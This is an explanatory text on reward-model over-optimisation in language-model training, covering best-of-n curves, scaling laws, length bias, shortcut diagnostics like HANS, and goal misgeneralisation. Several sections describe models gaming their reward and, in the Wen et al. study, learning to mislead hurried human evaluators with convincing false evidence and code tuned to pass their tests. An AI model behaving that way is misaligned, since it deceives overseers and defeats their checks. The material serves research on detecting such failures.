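Each post and each summary appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so $c$ and $g$ cancel and only the matching terms remain. Half of $D$ is the average value of faithfulness.

In an invented example, the reward model scores $y$ at 2.0 and $y'$ at 1.3 on the original post, so faithfulness seems to add 0.7 points. If the scores on the changed post are 1.0 for $y$ and 1.7 for $y'$, then $D=1.4$ and the estimate holds. If they are instead 1.7 for $y$ and 1.0 for $y'$, then $D=0$. The reward model then scores $y$ higher whichever post it is given, perhaps because it treats a sister lending money as more plausible than one borrowing it. With the original post alone, this would have looked like faithfulness.

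The developer has to change the post consistently. If one sentence says that the poster borrowed the money and another still complains that her brother hasn't repaid her, neither summary is clearly right. Short posts with a single reversible fact are the easiest to use, so this test is better for detecting whether a reward model checks facts at all than for measuring how well it checks them in a long document.

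## Optimising against the reward and checking quality independently

Controlled edits reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for. A policy in training searches more widely, because it writes many different outputs and learns to repeat whatever scores well. Developers can run a similar search before relying on a reward model. They optimise outputs for higher scores in stages, have independent judges assess quality at each stage, and look for the point where the score keeps rising but quality does not.

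### Pushing the score up in stages

The simplest version uses best-of-n and needs no training. For each of several hundred posts, the starting model writes a pool of summaries and the reward model scores them. The developer then takes the highest-scoring of n summaries, with n set to 4, 16, 64 and so on. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

A single pool can supply the results for every n. If its N summaries are in order from the lowest score to the highest, the summary in place i is the best of a random n with probability

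$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Averaging quality using these probabilities as weights gives a steadier estimate than repeatedly drawing n summaries. However, it requires a quality rating for nearly every summary in the pool, so it mainly suits experiments in which a model does the judging. Human judges can instead read only the winners of repeated draws.

The KL divergence from the starting model shows how far each stage has moved. For best-of-n it is

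$$\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's outputs that a summary outscores. Choosing the best of $n$ summaries makes that summary $nu^{n-1}$ times as probable as it was under the starting model. The logarithm of this factor is $\log n+(n-1)\log u$, and the divergence is its average over the winners. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ among them, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. It grows slowly, reaching 3.2 at $n = 64$ and 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$.

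Lowering the KL penalty can take training much further. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and these ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. Halving the penalty multiplied the divergence by five, so developers who use this version should choose closely spaced penalties.

At every stage, the judges compare the outputs with a fixed alternative, such as a human-written summary, without knowing which stage an output comes from. With 400 comparisons per stage, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points.

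### The curve for the Reddit summariser

Stiennon and colleagues ran this test on an earlier version of their reward model. They trained policies with a range of KL penalties and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preference for them fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

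The researchers published samples from a policy at a divergence of about 250. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Other samples repeated the same misspellings and stock phrases, such as "stubbornly", "thoghtwise" and "pls halp", whatever the post was about. The researchers noted that these summaries still gave the rough gist.

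This is a documented case of verbal tics, almost the opposite of the fluent summariser. Heavy optimisation produced text that no one would have thought to include in a set of controlled edits. Any reader would notice the problem, though, and the team's final policies stayed much closer to the starting model, at divergences of 14 and 18.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward models with ROUGE, a fixed formula that measures word overlap. They used best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries from a small supervised model. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by a reward model's score. Over-optimisation is therefore not limited to learned rewards.

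Developers can also check a reward model without measuring a full curve, by collecting new comparisons between outputs of the current policy and testing whether the reward model still predicts labellers' choices. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models but only 50% of pairs from the policy trained on feedback. For the larger reward model, agreement fell from about 70% to 62%. Labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from about 71% to 60%, so the pairs from the policy trained on feedback may simply have been harder to judge.

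### A formula for the curve

Paying people to judge every point on such a curve is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they treated as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised outputs against the smaller models and tracked the true reward.

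With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true reward over the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. Both constants differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

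The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. As an invented example, suppose that $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.25$, and the reward model's own score rises by 1.2 points for each unit of $d$.

| n | KL divergence | d | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
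| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 2.14 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 3.44 | 0.81 |

True reward peaks at 1.0 when $d=2$, at about n = 148, and falls to about 0.81 at n = 10,000, while the score keeps rising. The two columns start to diverge long before the peak. The true reward curve is nearly flat around the peak, and 16 draws achieve 90% of the possible gain. Judges would therefore need an enormous number of comparisons to distinguish 64 draws from 148, but a developer who stops somewhat early loses very little.

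Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Training used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so the divergence at which best-of-n peaks doesn't reliably indicate when to stop training. When the researchers plotted true reward against the reward model's score, the two methods looked similar, although training reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues likewise found that best-of-n and trained policies with the same average score were of similar quality. Developers who use best-of-n results to forecast training should therefore compare the two methods at equal reward model scores.

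In these experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given divergence. It had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. If the result holds more widely, developers can save copies of the policy during one run and evaluate those, which takes much less compute than a separate run for each penalty.

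Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

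### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Gao and colleagues connect their results to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. One version of it involves only random error. Suppose that the score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. If selection raises the score by one point, true quality rises on average by

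$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has half the variance of quality, each extra point of score brings two thirds of a point of quality. The score overstates the improvement, but quality never falls.

A fall in quality must have some other cause. Gao and colleagues expect it to come mainly from outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers much longer than any it was trained on. A gap between score and quality may be only noise, but a fall in quality suggests that the policy is exploiting a feature outside the range where that feature correlated with quality.

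### More feedback raises the peak slowly

The same pattern appears in DPO and similar methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well. A parabola in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the results are better evidence that quality rises and then falls than for the exact formula. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

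Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed, they prove that the gain $\Delta$ cannot exceed

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the brackets limits the gain when there is little optimisation, and it matches the square-root rise in Gao's curves. The second limits the gain according to the amount of data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest, so the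 best possible choice is the best relevant response among those compared.

The KL divergence a developer allows should therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much feedback would justify about 2.3 more units. The data provide no guidance for optimisation beyond that limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and, for each $M$, found the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest reward model, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a linear fit in $M$. The trend persisted when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

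A line in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the square-root form is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The study used no human judgements and trained no policies by reinforcement learning.

### How much of the gain comes from length

An over-optimisation curve shows that score and quality have diverged, but not which feature is responsible. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD).

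They sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band:

$$\text{gain within bands}=\sum_b w_b\left(\bar r_b^{\text{after}}-\bar r_b^{\text{before}}\right)$$

where $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in band $b$ and $w_b$ is the band's share of all the answers. Dividing this by the total gain gives the share that does not come from moving to longer answers.

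Suppose a summariser writes 80 short summaries and 20 long ones before training, and 20 short and 80 long ones afterwards. The average reward rises from 1.0 to 1.1 for short summaries and from 2.0 to 2.1 for long ones. The overall average rises by 0.7, from 1.2 to 1.9, but the average at each length rises by only 0.1. The other 0.6, about 86% of the increase, comes from writing more long summaries.

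| Dataset | Average length before and after (tokens) | Total gain in reward | Gain within length bands | Share not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The method requires answers of similar length from before and after training, and WebGPT and Stack had few of these. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. The 2% figure is probably too low, but length still accounts for most of the gain in two of the three cases. Stack's answers were already close to the maximum length before training, which left less to gain from lengthening them.

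Length was much more strongly associated with the reward models' scores than with the labels in the preference data. Always choosing the longer answer would match 56% to 63% of the labels, while the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72 among answers to the same question.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured nothing but length:

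$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens, with $L$ set between 120 and 250. A simpler method, included for comparison, drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. Simulated judges built on OpenAI models compared each method's answers with the starting model's.

| Dataset | Trained on the reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight answers |
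|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training on length alone produced almost exactly the same win rates as training on the reward models, so these results provide no evidence that the policies learned anything from the reward models beyond length. Some of the effect may come from the judges, which could favour long answers.

However, the policies trained on length learned to do more than write longer answers. On WebGPT, their answers won more often than the longest-of-eight answers despite being shorter on average (118 tokens against 141). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so pushed the policy to add descriptive detail. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. A reward for length can therefore lead to better answers if something else discourages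 padding.

### When longer answers really are better

After Stiennon and colleagues used regression to correct for length, labellers still preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

Length mattered much less in Stiennon's study than in two of Singhal's three cases, probably in part because Stiennon's summaries could not exceed 48 tokens, which left little room for padding. The studies also measured different things, as Singhal broke down the reward model's score by length band, whereas Stiennon's regression analysed people's choices.

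Like the length-adjusted arena rankings, both methods can remove real improvements along with any padding. This seems to matter in Stiennon's data, where labellers rated the feedback-trained summaries higher on every quality they assessed, but the advantage was largest for coverage, which benefits most directly from extra words. On news articles, the larger feedback-trained model's summaries averaged 175 characters, and an extra 100 characters went with a rating 0.87 points higher on a seven-point scale. For the human-written summaries, which averaged 314 characters, the increase was only 0.14 points. Extra length therefore seems to help short summaries much more than long ones.

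A length control shows whether training has achieved anything besides longer summaries, but it can't establish that the extra length is a fault. If training has achieved nothing else, the developer could probably have got the same result without training, by asking the starting model for longer summaries. Those summaries are therefore a useful baseline.

Developers can check whether extra length improves responses by plotting both the reward and careful readers' ratings against length. If the ratings stop rising at 45 tokens but the reward keeps rising, length is a reasonable guide to quality up to 45 tokens, and beyond that the reward favours length that doesn't improve quality.

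The same approach works for fluency. People who haven't seen the post rate how fluent each summary is, and the developer compares the accuracy of equally fluent summaries from before and after training. The fluency equivalent of training on length alone is to train a policy against a reward model that isn't given the post. If judges like this policy's summaries as much as the normal policy's, either the normal reward model or the judges are making little use of the post.

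### When the independent judge is fooled too

All these tests rely on the judge's ability to recognise quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out errors in the human judgements, which a policy can also learn to exploit.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with two tasks that have known correct answers. In the first, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, an average of 34 per problem.

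The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preference data. For the programs, the reward depended only on passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written just two or three simple tests.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had the story and three minutes per question, but reading the story's 5,000 tokens takes much longer. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which model had produced an answer.

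| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Wrong answers approved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in problem difficulty cannot explain the increase. The evaluators had not become careless either. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

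After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs had more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluators' tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easy to find.

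### A dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the story questions. During training, the program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward models did not receive the story at all, so they could judge only how plausible the policy's argument sounded.

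They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and full stories for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but does not by itself explain the original fall in accuracy.

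Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found that the code truncated about 30% of the programming problems and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. In a version posted on LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that many developers truncate long inputs, and that people with limited time cannot check a long text either.

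The critique greatly weakens the story questions as evidence about ordinary training, where developers would normally give the reward model the source. It weakens the programming result less. But because the reward model did not see the stories, the story experiment is also unusually similar to the fluent summariser. The reward could depend only on how convincing the text was, and hurried judges were then more easily convinced by wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence of what can happen when neither the reward model nor the judge properly checks the source.

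### Measuring the judge as well as the model

A developer can watch for this by measuring the judges' mistakes at each stage. Suppose that a share $q$ of the summaries is faithful, and that judges approve a share $t$ of the faithful ones and $f$ of the unfaithful ones. The approval rate is then

$$A=qt+(1-q)f$$

In an invented example, 60% of summaries are faithful both before and after training, and judges approve 90% of the faithful ones. If training raises their approval of unfaithful summaries from 30% to 50%, overall approval rises from 66% to 74%. Someone tracking only approval would see progress, even though the summaries are no more faithful.

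To measure $f$, careful readers first identify unfaithful summaries at each stage, with plenty of time and the relevant sentences of the post marked. The ordinary judges then assess these summaries, mixed in with faithful ones. The errors should come from the policy at that stage, because errors that the developer planted or the starting model made may be easier to spot than those that remain after training. With 100 unfaithful summaries per stage, the margin of error on the change between two stages is about 14 points, small enough to detect increases like the 18 to 24 points that Wen and colleagues found.

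## Testing the trained model where the task and the proxy disagree

Most posts can be summarized both fluently and faithfully, so a policy's ordinary summaries reveal little about which quality it has learned to produce. Developers can learn more from a diagnostic set, a collection of test items on which the intended task and a named proxy lead to different answers. They can use one on a finished model without access to its reward model or training data.

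### A test for word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS, the best-known diagnostic set, to test models on natural language inference, the premise-and-hypothesis task described earlier. They suspected that models were only checking whether the premise contained all the hypothesis's words. That rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same hypothesis.

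The standard training set, MNLI, did little to discourage this shortcut. Of its 392,702 pairs, 2,158 supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contained a negation, so a model could classify them correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation.

HANS covers three versions of the rule, in which the hypothesis reuses any words from the premise, an unbroken run of them, or a complete clause. For each version, the researchers wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions,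 so that unfamiliar grammar could not explain a failure.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. All four did well on MNLI's own test, where BERT scored about 84%. On HANS, they were almost always right where the overlap rule gives the right answer. Where the rule gives the wrong answer, most scores were below 10%, although guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, which is the same kind of reversal as in the false summary of the brother's debt.

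The models might have been unable to understand the sentences, so McCoy and colleagues looked for evidence that people and models could understand them. Linguists scored 97% on a sample and crowdworkers 76%, and the crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves of HANS. Earlier research had found BERT good at grammatical tasks that require identifying a sentence's subject. When the researchers added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, about 8% of its original size, most of the models did very well on HANS. The researchers concluded that the failure came largely from the training data rather than a lack of capacity.

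### Reading both halves of the test

A diagnostic set also needs items on which the proxy gives the right answer. Suppose that, on each two-choice item, a model follows the proxy with probability $p$, does the task correctly with probability $t$, and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is then

$$a=p+t+\frac{1-p-t}{2},\qquad c=t+\frac{1-p-t}{2}$$

where $a$ is for items on which proxy and task agree, and $c$ is for items on which they conflict. Subtracting and adding the two gives $p=a-c$ and $t=a+c-1$.

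Real models need not work this way, but the calculation separates failures that look alike in an average score. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran part of HANS on several chatbots in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*. These are their results for hypotheses that repeat an unbroken run of words from the premise, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Proxy and task agree ($a$) | Proxy and task conflict ($c$) | Implied proxy use ($p$) | Implied task ability ($t$) |
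|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.8% | 73.5% | 22% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.6% | 58.3% | 0% | 17% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.7% | 6.0% | 94% | 6% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA2-Chat-13B have similar averages, 58% and 53%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors look like a lack of ability, while the LLaMA model's fit the shortcut. A general tendency to answer "yes, the premise supports it" would produce the same pattern as the LLaMA model's errors, so a developer should also include pairs with little word overlap to tell the two apart.

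Later models have done much better on HANS than BERT did, though not uniformly. GPT-4 was right on all the conflicting items that tested word overlap in any order. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) measured GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set at 82%. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training still scores only 1% to 10% on the conflicting items. The GPT results are a poor guide to what current models can do, because they are for models from 2023 and 2024.

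The prompt can change the results considerably. Yuan and colleagues found that three worked examples from MNLI lowered LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy on one set of conflicting items from 40.7% to 3.6%. But Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with even one, possibly because the examples came from HANS itself and so showed that the shortcut would fail. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues also trained two models from scratch and found almost no HANS items in the training text, so leaked test items are an unlikely explanation.

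A better score can also come from a new bias. When Min and colleagues added diagrams of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score on HANS rose from 82% to 87%, but its score on MNLI fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model reject more hypotheses of every kind. A similar problem arose when McCoy and colleagues added training examples that used passive sentences only in pairs where the premise did not support the hypothesis. BERT then scored 0% on passive examples where the premise did support it.

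### Four tests for a summariser

A summariser writes text instead of choosing between two answers, so careful readers have to grade its output. The test items can still come in pairs, with one source text where fluency and faithfulness conflict and a similar one where they do not.

The simplest test is to change one fact in a post and see whether the summary changes with it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) makes such edits to find out whether a summary has left out a fact. A valid edit must change the meaning and not merely the wording, keep the same type of fact in the same form, and leave the text grammatical and plausible. The method keeps the summary fixed and measures how much less probable a language model finds it after the change. Applied to the policy itself, this is

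$$S=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x')$$

where $x$ is the original post, $x'$ the altered one and $y$ the summary of the original. If the policy is 20 times more likely to write $y$ for the original post, $S$ is about 3. If $S$ is near zero, the altered fact had little influence on the summary. An edit that only paraphrases the fact should also give a value near zero, which makes it a useful control.

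Developers should choose facts that could not have been in the model's training data. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that when a text contradicts common knowledge, models often answer from common knowledge instead. A summary that restores a famous person's real birthplace might therefore reflect background knowledge rather than a preference for fluency. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) isolates the effect of background knowledge by comparing texts that agree with what the model learned in training, texts that contradict it and texts about imaginary things. The brother's debt is a suitable subject because no training data could show who really owed the money.

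Edited sources are also easier to interpret than naturally occurring ones. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) points out that a biased summary may just be repeating a bias in the original article. In *AdvSumm* (2025), researchers changed the nationalities in articles and counted how often the summaries contained invented information. When the articles mentioned Asian nationalities, this happened significantly more often with BART, an older summariser, than with a version of BART trained to reduce bias.

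Another test swaps who did what. One post says that Anna lent Tom money, and a second, otherwise identical post says that Tom lent Anna money. The developer counts a success only if the model summarizes both posts correctly. A model that always writes the more familiar story gets half the summaries right but none of the pairs.

Some sources can't be summarised both smoothly and faithfully. Two witnesses may disagree about a date, a story may have no ending, or a finding may hold only for some patients at one hospital. If the model has learned to favour fluency, we would expect it to pick one date, supply an ending or drop the qualification. For comparison, a matched source might give a single date. The length limit should leave room for the awkward but faithful summary, or a preference for brevity could produce the same errors.

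Finally, developers can move to a new domain. A policy trained on Reddit posts might summarise court notices or laboratory reports. A drop in accuracy there is ambiguous on its own, so they should include smooth and awkward cases in both domains. In an invented result with 200 sources of each kind, these are the shares of faithful summaries:

| Source | Faithful summary reads smoothly | Faithful summary is awkward |
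|---|---|---|
| Reddit post | 95% | 70% |
| Laboratory report | 85% | 60% |

The model scores 10 points lower in the unfamiliar domain and 25 points lower on awkward writing, which suggests that its main problem is a preference for fluency. The difference between 95% and 70% has a margin of error of about seven points. If the model had scored 60% and 58% on the reports and 95% and 93% on the posts, lack of ability in the new domain would be the better explanation.

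Awkward sources may also be harder to understand. Developers can check for this by asking the model a direct question, such as whether the witnesses agreed about the date, and by requesting rough notes instead of prose.

| Check | Result that points to a fluency proxy | Result that points to lack of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the disputed fact | Right answer, wrong summary | Wrong answer and wrong summary |
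| Direction of the errors | Towards a simpler, smoother story | In many directions |
| Request for rough notes | Most errors disappear | The errors remain |

### Overgeneralised summaries of scientific papers

Scientific results suit this kind of test because an accurate summary often has to keep awkward details, such as a percentage, a past tense or a description of the sample. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. The summaries covered 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full clinical articles.

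They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can turn a statement about a certain number of people into one about people in general, change a past-tense result into the present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation. For all the models combined, the odds of such a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts.

For the clinical articles, the researchers also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). At that ratio, if half of the human summaries contained a broad conclusion, about 83% of the models' summaries would. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

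The models varied widely. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 to 80 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, depending on the prompt. The three Claude models' summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals. The comparison with experts included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, so the ratio of 4.85 does not apply to every model in the study.

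Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%. Temperature changes how a model picks words, not what it has learned, so the models in that comparison could probably write narrower conclusions than they often did.

These fluent summaries depart from their sources, but a broader conclusion is not always false. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original text and did not judge whether the evidence justified a wider claim. Some readers may reasonably prefer "the treatment helps" to a sentence full of qualifications. The comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, described earlier, found a related pattern in two more recent models, which did better than human writers on coherence but not on faithfulness.

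### Did feedback training cause the errors?

Neither study shows that feedback training caused these errors. Peters and Chin-Yee cite research showing that scientists and science reporters often overgeneralise too, so a model could learn the habit by imitating their writing. Comparing older and newer products does not show whether feedback training is the cause either, because the products also differ in size, data and many other respects.

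The comparison that would help is between copies of the same model from before and after feedback training, with the same sources, prompts and temperature. Let $u$ be the share of summaries that are unfaithful. The effect of interest is

$$E=\big(u^{\text{after}}_{\text{awkward}}-u^{\text{before}}_{\text{awkward}}\big)-\big(u^{\text{after}}_{\text{smooth}}-u^{\text{before}}_{\text{smooth}}\big)$$

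In an invented example, errors rise from 12% to 30% on awkward sources and fall from 5% to 4% on smooth ones, so $E$ is 19 points. Training has made the model worse only where fluency and faithfulness conflict. To test whether the reward caused this, the developer could train another copy for just as long with a reward based on factual accuracy. If $E$ stays near zero for that copy, the extra training alone did not cause the errors.

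Developers can also trace where single words in a summary come from. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) compares a summariser's next-word prediction with those of two other models, one trained to summarise without seeing the source and one with no summary training. If the model with no summary training already gives the word a high probability, the word probably comes from the original training text. The researchers used this method to find news articles that a model had apparently memorised. Adding a feedback-trained model to the comparison could show which fluent but unsupported phrases appear only after feedback training.

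### A habit or an objective?

Even if feedback training caused the errors, they could come from a habit or an objective. A habit is a fixed response to a type of input, such as always dropping the phrase "in one hospital". A model with an objective changes its behaviour when doing something else would serve that objective better. If judges came to prefer rough notes, a summariser that pursued approval would switch to writing them, whereas one with a habit of writing smooth prose would not.

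Shah and colleagues set three conditions for an example of goal misgeneralisation. The model must behave well in training and badly in a new setting. It must clearly keep its abilities in the new setting. And it must be nearly optimal at some non-trivial task other than the intended one.

An experiment in a simulated 3D world illustrates the difference between lacking an ability and skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of ability. When they gave it a partner that always chose the wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner and kept losing reward, although it could observe the losses.

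Shah and colleagues' language-model example is Gopher's question "What's 6?", described earlier. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so it had kept its abilities. When there were no unknowns, what it did was consistent with a goal of asking at least one question before answering. But a simple habit of starting with a question would look the same, and Shah and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that does not distinguish between the two.

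Meeting the third requirement is also weak evidence when the model is a fluent summariser, because nearly every current model writes fluently. Stronger evidence would be the model sacrificing accuracy for fluency in several different ways, such as inventing an ending in one summary and dropping a qualification in another.

Ngo and colleagues explain that better predictions will help an agent that plans badly because it predicts the world poorly, but may let an agent with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively. By the same reasoning, making a fluency-seeking summariser more capable could make its errors more convincing.

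### Is reward itself the goal?

A model might also pursue the reward itself instead of any feature of the text, though Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against expecting this. In the kind of training used for the Reddit summariser, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and put it away, none of which has to involve thinking about reward.

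One objection is that training selects models that get a lot of reward, so it should produce models whose goal is reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing animals that aim to spread their genes. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it in training. On this view, rewarding fluent summaries would most directly produce a tendency to write fluently.

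Turner limited the argument to certain training methods and accepted that an agent designed to plan for maximum reward would pursue reward. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's essay, the writer gwern considers reward the real target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

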